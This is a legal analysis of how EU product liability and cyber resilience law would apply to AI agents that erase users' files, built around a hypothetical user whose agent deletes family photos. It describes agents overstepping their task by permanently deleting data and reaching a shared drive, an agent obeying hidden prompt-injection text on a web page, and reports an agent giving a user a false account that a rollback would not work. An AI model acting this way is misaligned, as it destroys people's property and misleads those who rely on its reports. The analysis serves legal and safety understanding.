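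However, the recital appears in a passage about products that learn or gain features after launch, so a vendor whose agent never changes could argue that the agent does not "develop" anything. Read literally, the recital would also make a manufacturer liable for any unexpected behaviour that causes harm, but Article 7(1) does not go that far. Since the article prevails, the recital is best read as meaning that a vendor cannot defend itself merely by saying that nobody foresaw the particular command.

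Warnings do not repair a defective design either. Under recital 31, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Cowork safely* has ten sections of advice on the company's desktop agent. It recommends a dedicated working folder and backups, and tells users that they remain responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf. Such advice may prevent accidents, but it would not make an otherwise defective agent safe in law. Warnings can still affect the outcome by defining what the product is for. If a vendor clearly sells an agent only for disposable test machines, the public cannot expect it to be safe on a family laptop. Putting that warning on a help page does not narrow the purpose if the vendor advertises the agent to families.

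### Better products, broad access and expert users

Article 7(3) partly protects vendors, because a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better product or an update exists or appears later. A claimant therefore cannot win just by showing that a competitor ships its agent in a sandbox, or that the vendor switched the sandbox on in its next version. Recital 35 explains the rule as a way to protect consumer choice and innovation.

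Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective for the "sole" reason that a better one exists, but a claimant can still use a competitor's product as evidence that a safer default was practical and affordable. A court can weigh that evidence with the risk, the advertising and the intended users. Article 7(3) helps the vendor even less if its own product already contains the sandbox, because the claimant is then comparing two settings of one product. The vendor might reply that different editions are different products.

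Broad access also makes agents useful, and vendors can fairly ask courts to consider this. Anthropic's account of auto mode calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation lists Docker, a common programming tool, as incompatible with its sandbox, so a coding agent that could never leave the sandbox would be useless for some jobs.

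Usefulness explains why users need a way to widen an agent's access, but not why the agent should start with full access. Containment can even make an agent more useful because, according to the same documentation, an agent inside clear boundaries can run safe commands without asking for permission each time. Usefulness is therefore a better answer to a claim that the vendor should have banned broad access than to a claim that broad access should not have been the default.

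Vendors' strongest argument rests on what expert users expect. Recital 30 considers the group a product is intended for, and Article 7(2)(h) refers to that group's specific needs. Professional programmers often want full access, keep backups and understand the commands on their screens. A court could decide that a tool sold only to them is acceptably safe without a default sandbox. The strength of this argument depends on how carefully experts supervise their agents in practice, and the published figures are not encouraging. The argument also has a limited effect on compensation, because the directive does not cover damage to professional data, which is mostly what experts work on.

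### What leading agents isolate by default

The documentation for three widely used agents shows no common standard for containment. Anthropic describes the sandbox in its coding agent, Claude Code, as "off by default". OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the sandbox in Codex as on by default. Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, runs tasks in a temporary environment on the company's servers. The table summarises these pages and Anthropic's announcement about approvals.

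| Agent | Protection at the start | Gaps in that protection |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | Sandbox on; the agent can write only in the current workspace; commands have no network access | The agent can change or delete most files inside the workspace |
| Claude Code | Sandbox off; on most individual and team plans, an automated check reviews actions and blocks risky ones | The check can miss a dangerous command; even when on, the sandbox covers only shell commands and does not work directly on Windows |
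| Cowork | Isolated cloud environment; access only to folders the user connects; a prompt before permanent deletion | None of this limits the agent when it operates the user's screen and apps directly |

By default, Codex makes the folder that stores a project's version history read-only, so the agent cannot easily destroy earlier saved versions. It also recommends starting in read-only mode in folders without version history, which would include most family photo folders.

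In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI system checks each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August, and an October update extended it to most of the company's other apps. Auto mode can stop a command the agent has chosen, but unlike a sandbox, it depends on another model's judgment.

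### How often users approve prompts

Anthropic also reports in its announcement that Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. This figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. Users do read some questions more critically, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions.

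In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. Anthropic was also explaining why it had replaced prompts with its own automated check. Even so, the true rate could be much higher than 13.6% and prompts would still not be a reliable safeguard. A family member who cannot read commands is unlikely to do much better than a professional.

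A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Vendors can therefore foresee that people will stop reading prompts or turn them off.

All three agents start with some protection beyond approval prompts for ordinary commands, so a vendor in 2028 that relies on prompts alone, or offers no protection at all, will find it hard to argue that customers should have expected nothing more. But the figures and documentation do not show that the public is entitled to a sandbox in every agent, since Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen different defaults for their coding agents. Industry practice would not settle the question anyway, because a whole industry can fall below the standard. The European AI Office had published no guidance on agents as of early 2026, according to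 Nannini and colleagues, so courts have no official benchmark either.

### Four sandbox arrangements

An agent sold without a sandbox is not automatically defective, because Article 7 concerns the overall level of safety, which other designs can provide. An email agent that can only write drafts may need no sandbox, and an agent that keeps every deleted file for 30 days may be safe enough for household use. An agent with full access to a family computer and no sandbox or other protection is probably defective. The vendor could argue that isolation was too expensive or technically immature, but that argument is hard to make when products on the market in 2026 already isolate agents by default.

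**The vendor offers a sandbox but leaves it off.** The vendor can hardly call isolation impractical, but it can argue that customers had a choice. That argument is weak for beginners, many of whom will never open the settings page or know why they should. It is stronger for programmers, particularly if the agent asks about the sandbox during installation or has another safeguard switched on. A court considering Claude Code, for example, would have to weigh its automated check as well as its disabled sandbox.

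**The user switches the sandbox off.** If the agent was safe as shipped and clearly explained the consequences, it is probably not defective, because dangerous use does not by itself make a product unsafe. The answer may differ if the sandbox interrupts ordinary tasks so often that most customers disable it. Running without the sandbox is then a foreseeable use, and a court should assess how safe the agent is in that state. The vendor could reduce the risk by letting users give the agent access to one more folder instead of removing every limit, or by switching the sandbox back on after the task. The user's carelessness may reduce compensation, but it does not affect whether the agent was defective.

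The claimant's position is usually strongest when a sandbox fails. A vendor that advertises a sandbox has told the public what to expect, and an agent that deletes files outside it during ordinary use does not meet that expectation. If a company sells the sandbox as a separate product, Article 7(2)(i) also requires courts to consider whether the product failed to prevent the damage it was meant to prevent. Recital 33 gives a smoke alarm as an example of such a product.

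A failure is less clearly a defect if a highly skilled attacker used a previously unknown flaw, since the public cannot expect perfect security. The case is simpler when the sandbox fails to start. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code then runs commands without it, although users can set the program to exit instead. Customers who have turned on a sandbox can reasonably expect the agent to stop, or at least to warn them clearly that the protection is missing.

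### Whether Marta's agent is defective

Marta's vendor offered a sandbox but left it off, and sold the agent to people who use one laptop for everything. The agent had no other protection that would have limited the loss. Both versions of her case support a finding of defect, for different reasons.

In version A, where the agent confused folders with similar names, Marta's better argument is that it erased thousands of files permanently when it could have moved them to a bin or worked on a copy. The missing sandbox is a weaker complaint, since many sandboxes would not have saved the photos. People have used recycle bins for decades and are entitled to expect that a program tidying their files will let them recover what it deletes. The vendor could reply that files in a bin still take up space, but it could have designed the agent to delete them after a few weeks.

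The vendor also argues in version A that the agent merely made a mistake, as all AI models do. A court might accept this if a single photo had gone missing. The argument is less convincing when one misreading destroyed the entire collection, because the vendor could foresee such misreadings and controlled how much damage they could do. The agent is therefore probably defective, though a court could still disagree, especially if it found that no clear standard for desktop agents existed in 2028.

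The sister's files make the defect easier to show. The agent did not need the shared drive for its task, so the usefulness of broad access does not justify it. Because the integrator added that access, the bundle is defective even if a court finds that the vendor's original agent was not.

In version B, the agent obeyed hidden text on a web page. This is a security vulnerability, which recital 32 names as a possible defect, and the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements provide a legal standard for judging it. Under recital 55, a third party's exploitation of a vulnerability, such as the stranger's here, should not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the vulnerability made the product less safe than the public may expect.

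The vendor might answer that its model resists nearly all prompt injections, and test results could make this plausible. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its automated reviewer in Codex. But the testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the results do not measure how well the newer models would withstand attacks designed for them. The evaluation also covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, whereas an attacker can put hidden text on thousands of pages.

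A very low attack success rate would still be relevant, because the public cannot expect an agent to resist every attack, but it would not justify letting a successful attack erase everything. Marta's vendor had a sandbox that could have blocked unfamiliar websites or protected the originals, but left it off for customers who were unlikely to find it. On these facts, a court would probably find the agent defective, and with more confidence than in version A.

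## Which companies in the supply chain are liable

Several companies can be liable for the same loss under the EU's Product Liability Directive, and the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Article 8 covers the manufacturer of the defective product, component makers, importers and, in narrower circumstances, resellers and online marketplaces. An integrator that builds another company's agent into its own product is therefore liable for defects in that agent. A business that only runs an agent is usually not liable under these rules, but it can count as a manufacturer if it develops the agent or substantially changes it.

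### Who counts as a manufacturer

Under Article 4(10) of the European Union directive, a company is a manufacturer if it develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on it. So a company can be an agent's manufacturer without writing any code. If a bank hires a contractor to build a budgeting agent and offers it to customers under the bank's name, both the bank and the contractor are manufacturers. Recital 36 also includes a company that lets someone else put the company's name on a product, because the name suggests that the company took part in production or accepts responsibility. A shop that sells an agent under the vendor's name, with the shop's logo only on the invoice, probably does not present itself as the maker.

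Article 4(10)(c) also counts companies that make a product for their own use as manufacturers. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) connects this to *Veedfald* (2001). In that case, one hospital produced a defective liquid, and another hospital run by the same municipality used it to treat a patient. The Court of Justice applied product liability even though the patient had received a medical service. The same reasoning supports a claim against the photo-printing company that builds its own agent to manage customers' albums. The institute warns that the comparison may fail if a court cannot meaningfully separate the software from the service.

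A company that uses someone else's agent to provide a service is in a different position from one that supplies an agent for customers to use. With a hosted agent, it can be hard to tell which of the two a company is doing. The European Law Institute tentatively proposes four questions for deciding who the user is:

- Who chose this software for the task?
- Who decides when and how often it runs?
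- Who enters the prompts or other data?
- Who is the first to check the result?

If a bookkeeper runs an agent on clients' receipts and checks the results, the bookkeeper is the user and the clients receive a service. If the clients type their own requests into an agent on the bookkeeper's website, they are the users and the bookkeeper is supplying a product. Agents make it harder to identify the user, because after a single request an agent may itself decide when to take a hundred further steps. The customer who made the request still seems a better candidate than the company supplying the agent, because the company did not decide that the task should be done.

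### The other companies Article 8 makes liable

The table lists the companies an injured person can sue, with an example of each.

| Company | When it is liable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the product | The product is defective, or a defective component within its control causes the damage | An integrator that sells an agent bundle |
| Manufacturer of a component | The component is defective, makes the product defective and is within the product manufacturer's control | The vendor of the agent in that bundle |
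| Importer | The manufacturer is outside the EU | A company that first brings a foreign agent to the EU market |
| Authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU and has appointed it in writing | A compliance firm in Dublin |
| Fulfilment service provider | The manufacturer is outside the EU, and there is no importer or representative in the EU | A warehouse that packs and ships a device with a built-in agent |
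| Distributor | Nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request | A software reseller |
| Online marketplace | The same conditions apply, and an average consumer would think the marketplace, or a trader under its authority, supplies the product | An app store that presents an agent as its own |

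A small firm that agrees to handle a foreign vendor's paperwork as its authorised representative can become liable for everything the vendor's agent deletes, even if the firm has never seen the code. Such firms will probably charge for that risk or ask the vendor for a guarantee.

A customer who downloads an agent may have no company in the EU to hold responsible, although Freshfields write in Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026) that the list ensures there is always one. If a vendor outside the EU sells its agent directly from its own website and has no representative in the EU, there may be no separate importer, because the vendor itself placed the agent on the market. There is no fulfilment service provider either, since Article 4(13) covers only companies that store, package, address or dispatch goods. An app store would help the customer only if it gave the impression that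 it was supplying the agent. Otherwise, the customer has to sue the vendor and may need to enforce the judgment abroad.

### Connectors and the manufacturer's control

An agent often reaches email, calendars and storage accounts through connectors that other people wrote. Whether the agent's vendor is liable for a faulty connector depends on whether the connector was within the "manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), this covers any component that the manufacturer integrates, connects or supplies, or that it authorises or consents to someone else integrating, connecting or supplying.

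Under Recital 18, a manufacturer consents to another company's component if it presents the component as part of its own product. Merely making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component does not count as consent. Recital 50 gives the example of a television advertised as including a video app that the buyer has to download later from another company's website. If the app is defective, the television maker and the app's maker are both liable.

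A vendor that advertises "works with your cloud storage, connector included" is liable for the connector, even if the customer has to download it separately. Publishing the technical format for connectors does not alone make a vendor liable for one that a customer finds on a code-sharing site.

Many agents have a built-in directory of connectors, which falls between these two cases. If the vendor merely lists connectors, it can say that it only recommended them. If it also reviews each connector, marks it "verified" and installs it with one click, it looks more like a company that authorises the connection. A court would probably give more weight to what the customer saw, such as a screen that shows connectors as features of the agent, than to a line in the terms of service calling them "third-party content".

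If the vendor does not control a connector, the injured person can sue the connector's maker, provided the connector is itself a product (recital 36). This excludes volunteers who maintain free connectors non-commercially, so a defect that lies only in such a connector may leave nobody liable under the directive.

The vendor remains liable for defects in its own agent, including missing containment, whoever controls the connectors. If a faulty connector wrongly reports that a folder is empty, and the agent permanently deletes the folder without checking, a court could also find the agent defective for not allowing for such errors.

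### A model reached over the internet

The model behind Marta's agent is probably a related service, which counts as a component, so she can hold the maker of the finished product liable for a defect in the model.

Whether she can also sue the model provider is less clear. Article 8(1)(b) makes "the manufacturer of a defective component" liable, and components include related services. But Article 4(10) defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, and services as such are not products. Article 4(15) lists providers of related services separately from manufacturers, and Article 8 does not mention these providers. A model provider could argue that legislators left them out deliberately.

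The argument is probably wrong for AI models. Recital 13 treats software as a product even when customers use it through the cloud, so a company that hosts a model for others to build on is likely a manufacturer in its own right. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, took the same view of a model built into a car's driving system. If the model caused a crash, its provider would be liable alongside the carmaker, unless the model was free and open-source software supplied non-commercially.

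Bertuzzi also expected model providers to rely on *Krone*, the horseradish case, and argue that a model's output is only information. The European Law Institute would apply *Krone* to information that a system displays, such as another person's post, as distinct from information the system generates through its own functions. A deletion command written by a model is generated information, so *Krone* should not help the provider much.

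Article 11(1)(f) gives the model provider a better defence. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the finished product's defect is attributable to that product's design or to the manufacturer's instructions to the component maker. If an agent's vendor has let an ordinary model mistake erase a whole disk, the model provider can plausibly blame the vendor's design. The provider can support this argument with documentation that tells developers to isolate their agents.

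The defence is weaker if the provider advertised the model as safe to run without supervision, or if an update made the model issue destructive commands much more often. The defect may then come from both the model and the agent, and Article 11(1)(f) does not specify whether the product's design must be the only cause. The Court of Justice read the exemptions in the old directive narrowly. If it does the same here, a provider whose model contributed substantially to the defect will remain liable. A company that supplies both the model and the agent cannot use this defence, because it would be blaming its own design.

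The reference to instructions probably concerns specifications, such as a vendor ordering a model that never refuses a command. Because the standing instructions that a vendor's agent sends with each request go to the model and not to the company behind it, they fit better under the design of the product, which leads to the same result.

### Changing someone else's agent

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it or puts it into service becomes a manufacturer. An integrator is often liable even without this rule. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act treats a company that assembles components into a new product under its own name as the manufacturer of the whole product. Article 4(10) of the directive leads to the same result. Article 8(2) matters more for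 a reseller that changes an agent but keeps the vendor's name on it, or a business that adapts an agent for its own work.

The table applies the threshold in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act to changes a reseller might make. The Act probably governs downloaded agents. The table covers only changes that the vendor neither agreed to nor covered in its risk assessment. No court or authority has yet decided any of these cases.

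| Change | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) that changes its tone | No | The purpose and the risks stay the same |
| A new system prompt that turns a coding agent into a household payments agent | Probably | The intended purpose changes |
| An added tool that reads incoming email | Probably | Strangers gain a new route for prompt injection |
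| File access widened from one folder to every drive | Probably | The same mistake or attack can destroy far more |
| A removed sandbox | Almost certainly | The agent loses a main protection against attacks |
| A model lightly fine-tuned on a company's writing style | Probably not | The agent's powers and purpose stay the same |
| A model fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous commands | Probably | The agent loses a safeguard |

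According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg proposed a similar division for the AI Act in 2025. They class system prompts and minor fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples) as insubstantial changes, and heavier fine-tuning and jailbreaking (bypassing a model's safeguards) as substantial ones.

A list based on techniques is easy to apply, but companies can exploit it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that a business could steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had made no substantial modification, even if the effect was the same. This should work less well under the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines substantial modification by the effect of a change rather than the technique. A prompt that tells the agent never to ask before deleting files is still a hard case, because it makes accidents more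 likely but does not extend the agent's access or remove any technical limit.

#### Changes the vendor allowed

Article 8(2) applies only to changes outside the original manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5)(a), a change is within that control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A vendor that includes a "disable sandbox" switch has arguably consented to customers using it. A reseller that uses the switch to disable the sandbox before supplying the agent may then avoid becoming a manufacturer under Article 8(2), and the vendor would find it harder to blame the reseller.

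Article 4(5)(b) also defines control as the ability to supply updates. On a literal reading, every change to an updatable agent would be within the vendor's control, and Article 8(2) would hardly ever apply to software. Bertuzzi expected the update rule to make it difficult for model providers to blame a customer's modifications. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby group, told him that the concept of control doesn't fit how software works, since customers can deploy it in many ways. A court could avoid the literal reading by asking whether the vendor agreed to the particular change, which is already the test for modifications under Article 4(5)(a).

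#### Supplying the changed agent or using it in business

Someone who changes an agent becomes a manufacturer only if they also supply the changed version commercially or put it into service. A parent who removes the sandbox on a home computer does neither. If a hotel buys a booking agent, gives it access to guests' accounts and runs it for those guests, the hotel probably puts a new product into service. If the agent then deletes a guest's private files, the guest could sue the hotel as a manufacturer.

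The hotel would probably still not have a manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, because Article 22 (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 22 CRA*) covers only modified products that are made available on the market.

Nothing in Article 8(2) ends the original developer's liability for defects that an AI agent had before a business user modified it. According to a February 2026 commentary on the legal directory Chambers, a business user who modifies an AI product is treated as its manufacturer and takes over the original developer's legal risk. This is a useful warning, but it goes too far if it implies that the developer is always released from liability.

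Under Article 11(1)(g), a modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its change did not affect. For example, if a reseller only adds a German-language menu and a bug in the vendor's original code deletes files, the reseller is not liable as a modifier. The Act also limits a modifier's duties to the changed part, unless the change affects the security of the whole product. Orrick adds that manufacturers do not have to repeat tests for aspects that a modification does not affect. Removing a sandbox would usually affect the whole product, since everything the agent does then runs without that protection.

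### Joint liability and recourse

If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable. The injured person can claim the full amount from any of them but cannot collect it twice. She does not have to work out how much each company contributed, which would be very difficult without seeing how the agent, the model and the connector interact. If one company goes bankrupt, she can still recover the full amount from another that is able to pay.

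The company that pays can seek a contribution (recourse) from the other liable companies under Article 14. National law determines the shares. A court might consider which company created the danger, which could have prevented it most easily and what their contracts provide. These contracts do not affect the injured person's claim, because Article 15 prohibits any clause that limits or excludes liability towards her.

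Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that integrates a software component has no right of recourse against the component's maker if the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market, even if it has since grown, and the manufacturer agreed by contract to waive recourse. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. These figures include partner and linked companies, so a large group cannot qualify by moving its connector business into a small subsidiary.

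It is unclear whether a large model provider can obtain the same waiver. The special rule could imply that only small companies may have one. But Article 15 prohibits only exclusions of liability towards the injured person, and Article 14 leaves recourse to national law, which usually lets businesses divide risks between themselves. The reading that allows large providers a waiver therefore seems somewhat better, though some countries' rules on unfair business terms could still invalidate a one-sided clause.

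Bertuzzi reported that AI companies might use licensing agreements to ask customers to waive the right to recover compensation from them. A small integrator would then have to compensate consumers for a defect in a large company's model and could not recover the money from that company. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter told him that developers may want to negotiate indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's losses, and consider insurance for the remaining risk.

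### Who pays for the files on Marta's laptop

The integrator is the easiest company for Marta to sue because it is in the EU and, as the manufacturer of the bundle, is liable for defects in the agent it built in. She can also sue the vendor as the maker of a defective component, but may have to enforce a judgment abroad. The model provider would probably escape liability under Article 11(1)(f), because the vendor designed an agent that let one bad command erase thousands of files. The volunteer who maintains the connector is exempt.

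Suppose a court finds the bundle defective and attributes €600 of Marta's data recovery bill to her family photos. Her sister spent €400 recovering her own private files from the shared drive. Both sue the integrator, which pays the full €1,000.

The integrator then seeks reimbursement from the vendor. The vendor has a good defence under Article 11(1)(f) for the sister's €400, because the integrator's credentials gave the agent access to the shared drive. Its defence is weaker for Marta's €600, because it designed the permanent deletion and left the sandbox off. If the court assigns the vendor two-thirds of the €600, the integrator recovers €400 and bears the remaining €600 of the total loss.

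The table shows how the result changes with the facts. In every row, the sisters receive €1,000 from the integrator.

| Situation | Integrator recovers | Integrator finally bears |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor pays its share | €400 | €600 |
| The vendor was a small enterprise and the integrator waived recourse | €0 | €1,000 |
| The vendor is bankrupt or does not pay | €0 | €1,000 |
| A fault in the free connector caused the whole loss, and only the integrator had added the connector | €0 | €1,000 |

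In the last row, the integrator cannot recover anything from the volunteer under Article 14, because that article covers only companies and people who are themselves liable under Article 8. If the vendor had already built the connector into its agent, the integrator could seek a share of the loss from the vendor, but neither company could pass the loss on to the volunteer under the directive.

A claim for €400 against a company outside the EU is hardly worth bringing. If the same defect caused 2,000 customers the same loss as Marta, the vendor's share would be €800,000, which the integrator would have good reason to pursue. The integrator would do better to secure an indemnity before launch, ideally backed by insurance or by money held in the EU.

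Marta would be much worse off if she had downloaded the agent directly from the vendor's website. With no integrator, importer or authorised representative in the EU, she would have to pursue the vendor itself for €600. Article 8(5) allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for people who cannot recover from anyone liable under the directive.

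## Proof and defences

An injured person who claims under the Product Liability Directive must prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between the two (Article 10(1)). Courts can order the company to hand over evidence, and in some situations they must presume the defect or the causal link unless the company disproves it. These rules suit a claim about missing containment fairly well, because default settings are much easier to examine than a model's behaviour. Most of the defences in Article 11 are weak against such a claim. The claimant will probably find it hardest to show that a particular safeguard would have saved her files.

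### What the claimant must prove

The EU directive leaves the standard of proof to national law, which often requires a high degree of probability (recital 48). In Germany the judge must be convinced that a fact is true, so a claimant who shows only that a defect is slightly more likely than not will normally lose, unless she can rely on a presumption.

Damage can be hard to prove if the agent erased the only copy of the data. The owner may need old messages with photos attached, or a technician's report, to show what was on the disk.

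The claimant chooses which defect to allege. She may need experts to compare error rates if she alleges that the model reasons badly, but the agent's settings and a short test may be enough to show that it could erase a whole disk permanently. The defect must also have caused the loss. If an agent confuses two folders and deletes the wrong one, the claimant cannot blame the lack of a list of approved websites, because such a list would not have prevented the mistake. She would do better to allege that the agent had no recycle bin.

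### Evidence that a court can order

Under Article 9(1), a claimant who has shown that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Freshfields expect disclosure in AI cases to include design documents, source code, training data and test reports. A claim about containment needs much less evidence, and most of it would come from the default settings, the vendor's risk assessment and earlier complaints about deleted files, none of which reveals how the model works.

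The vendor's risk assessment could be especially useful to a claimant. Orrick reports that, under the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer may not measure risks against its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. A vendor would therefore damage its case if it wrote in the assessment that the sandbox was off because customers disliked the setup screen.

Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must consider trade secrets. Courts can limit who reads a document or attends a hearing, or allow only redacted copies (recital 45). They can also require a company to present evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling a new document, such as a timeline from thousands of log entries. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* warns that explaining technical material to non-specialist judges takes time and money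 and may expose secrets. This concern is reasonable for a model's internals but much weaker for a settings file.

Article 9 covers disclosure only between the parties to a lawsuit. Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties, and disclosure before a lawsuit, to national law. If Marta sued only the integrator, she might not be able to get the model provider's records, which is one reason to sue more than one company. The defendant can also ask for evidence (Article 9(2)), such as her chat history with the agent or records from her disk. If a court allowed this, it would have to protect her clients' files.

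### What an agent's logs can show

A good log can settle most disputes about what happened.

| Log entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Whether the user authorised the deletion |
| Text the agent read before acting | Whether it misread a folder name or obeyed a prompt injection |
| Commands and their results | Which files it deleted and whether it bypassed the bin |
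| Approval prompts and answers | What the user knew when she clicked "yes" |
| Sandbox and permission settings | Whether the user had changed the defaults |
| Software and model versions | Whether the user had skipped an update |

An agent's own account of an incident is unreliable evidence. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he then used one to recover his data.

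If the company has a log and refuses to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective (Article 10(2)(a)). Freshfields think the presumption may also apply if the company discloses evidence in an incomprehensible form. The text is narrower, since the presumption refers only to Article 9(1) and the rule on clear presentation is in Article 9(6).

A company cannot disclose a log that never existed, but recital 46 treats a product without the legally required means of logging as breaching safety requirements, which also leads to a presumption of defect. The Cyber Resilience Act requires logging but lets the user opt out. If the claimant opted out, the product still had the means of logging, so this presumption does not apply. If the vendor erased the log after learning of the dispute, national rules on destroyed evidence may help the claimant.

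Even if a court presumes a defect because logs are missing, the claimant must still show a causal link to her loss, and the lack of logs did not cause the deletion of her photos. A court could solve this by presuming the defect that a log would have revealed, but the directive does not state that it should.

### Breaches, malfunctions and excessive difficulty

Under Article 10(2)(b), a court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. This rule fits a downloaded agent that ships with an insecure default and then follows a prompt injection, because the Act requires protection of data against manipulation. The rule is harder to apply to a mistaken deletion, since it is uncertain whether the Act covers mistakes.

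The claimant has to prove the breach. Reed Smith write that courts may presume a defect if a company cannot show that it followed the required security processes, which goes further than Article 10(2)(b). It is also unclear which breaches count. Freshfields write that a missing risk management system, for example, can trigger the presumption, which is hard to reconcile with their doubts about procedural breaches.

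An authority's order to switch on a sandbox would be evidence of a defect, but recital 34 states that such interventions should not by themselves create a presumption. If the authority also found a breach of the Act, the claimant could use that finding to support the presumption in Article 10(2)(b).

A third presumption covers damage from an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that wipes a disk when asked to summarise a letter has obviously malfunctioned. But Marta asked the agent to tidy her laptop, which involves deleting some files, so a court might want to see the log before calling the result an obvious malfunction.

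Once a defect is established, Article 10(3) requires the court to presume the causal link if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. Lost files are a typical result of unlimited power to delete. The vendor can rebut the presumption by showing that the missing safeguard would have made no difference.

Under Article 10(4), a claimant who faces excessive difficulty proving her case despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, has to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. She must argue that the difficulty exists, but she does not have to prove it or explain how the AI system works (recital 48). According to Bird & Bird, the rule grew out of patient associations' reports of problems proving causation in complex healthcare cases.

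Freshfields call this a de facto reversal of the burden of proof, which somewhat overstates it, since recital 48 expressly aims to avoid a reversal and the claimant must still establish likelihood. The rule is valuable when nobody can explain why a model chose a command. It is harder to invoke for a missing sandbox, because the vendor can reply that any competent expert could check the settings in an afternoon. A claimant who benefits from such an easy check can hardly claim excessive difficulty on the same point, though she might still need help proving the causal link.

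### Agents launched before 11 December 2027

The main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act start to apply a year after the new directive does. Article 69(2) of the Act exempts products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 unless they are substantially modified on or after that date. A claimant harmed by an agent placed on the market during that year therefore cannot normally base a presumption of defect on the Act's rules about secure defaults or reducing the impact of incidents.

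The exemption depends on the launch date, so its effects can last much longer than a year. Under the Commission's approach to software, a version first supplied in November 2027 keeps that date even if a customer downloads it in 2030. Recital 38 of the Act supports the opposite reading, because it applies the requirements to "each individual product" when it is placed on the market. A court might follow the recital, particularly for copies sold years later.

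A later substantial modification may only partly help the claimant. Suppose a vendor launches an agent with full disk access in 2027 and adds an email reader in 2028. If the Act then covers only the email reader, a breach there supports a claim about a malicious email, but the old file permissions remain outside the Act. The claimant could reply that reading strangers' messages makes those permissions more dangerous, so the change affects the whole agent's security.

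She has other ways to prove her case in the meantime:

- She can rely on the safety that the public is entitled to expect, which does not depend on any breach.
- The presumptions for withheld evidence, obvious malfunction and excessive difficulty apply from the start.
- She can cite the Act as evidence of what vendors already knew how to do, since the EU published it in November 2024.

The vendor would reply to the last point that legislators deliberately gave companies until December 2027. This is a good argument if the damage occurs in early 2027. It is weaker if the vendor still controls the agent in 2029, because the court then considers the safety expected at a later time.

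The General Product Safety Regulation already applies, and recital 46 of the directive names it as a source of safety requirements. The regulation protects consumers' health and safety, so it does little for someone who has lost photos. It could help in a case like the one Bird & Bird describe, in which a voice-activated device misinterprets a command about a water heater and injures someone.

Jones Day (2026) notes that the Act's reporting duties already cover these agents. Missing a reporting deadline probably does not create a presumption of defect, because a missed deadline is not a property of the product. A vendor's failure to warn users about an attack it knew of is more likely to create one, since the warning is meant to prevent further damage.

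A claimant should ask for the vendor's internal incident records as well as its official report, because the records may better show what the vendor knew. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a manufacturer becomes aware of an exploited vulnerability when an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty, but the reporting platform does not yet record that moment. The claimant does not have to prove knowledge to establish no-fault liability, but proving it helps to show that an attack was foreseeable.

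### Why compliance with the Act is not a complete defence

Under Article 7(1) of the directive, a product must provide both the safety the law requires and the safety people are entitled to expect. An agent can meet every requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act and still permanently delete a family's photos through an ordinary mistake. Article 57 of the Act gives authorities power to act against products that comply with it but are still dangerous.

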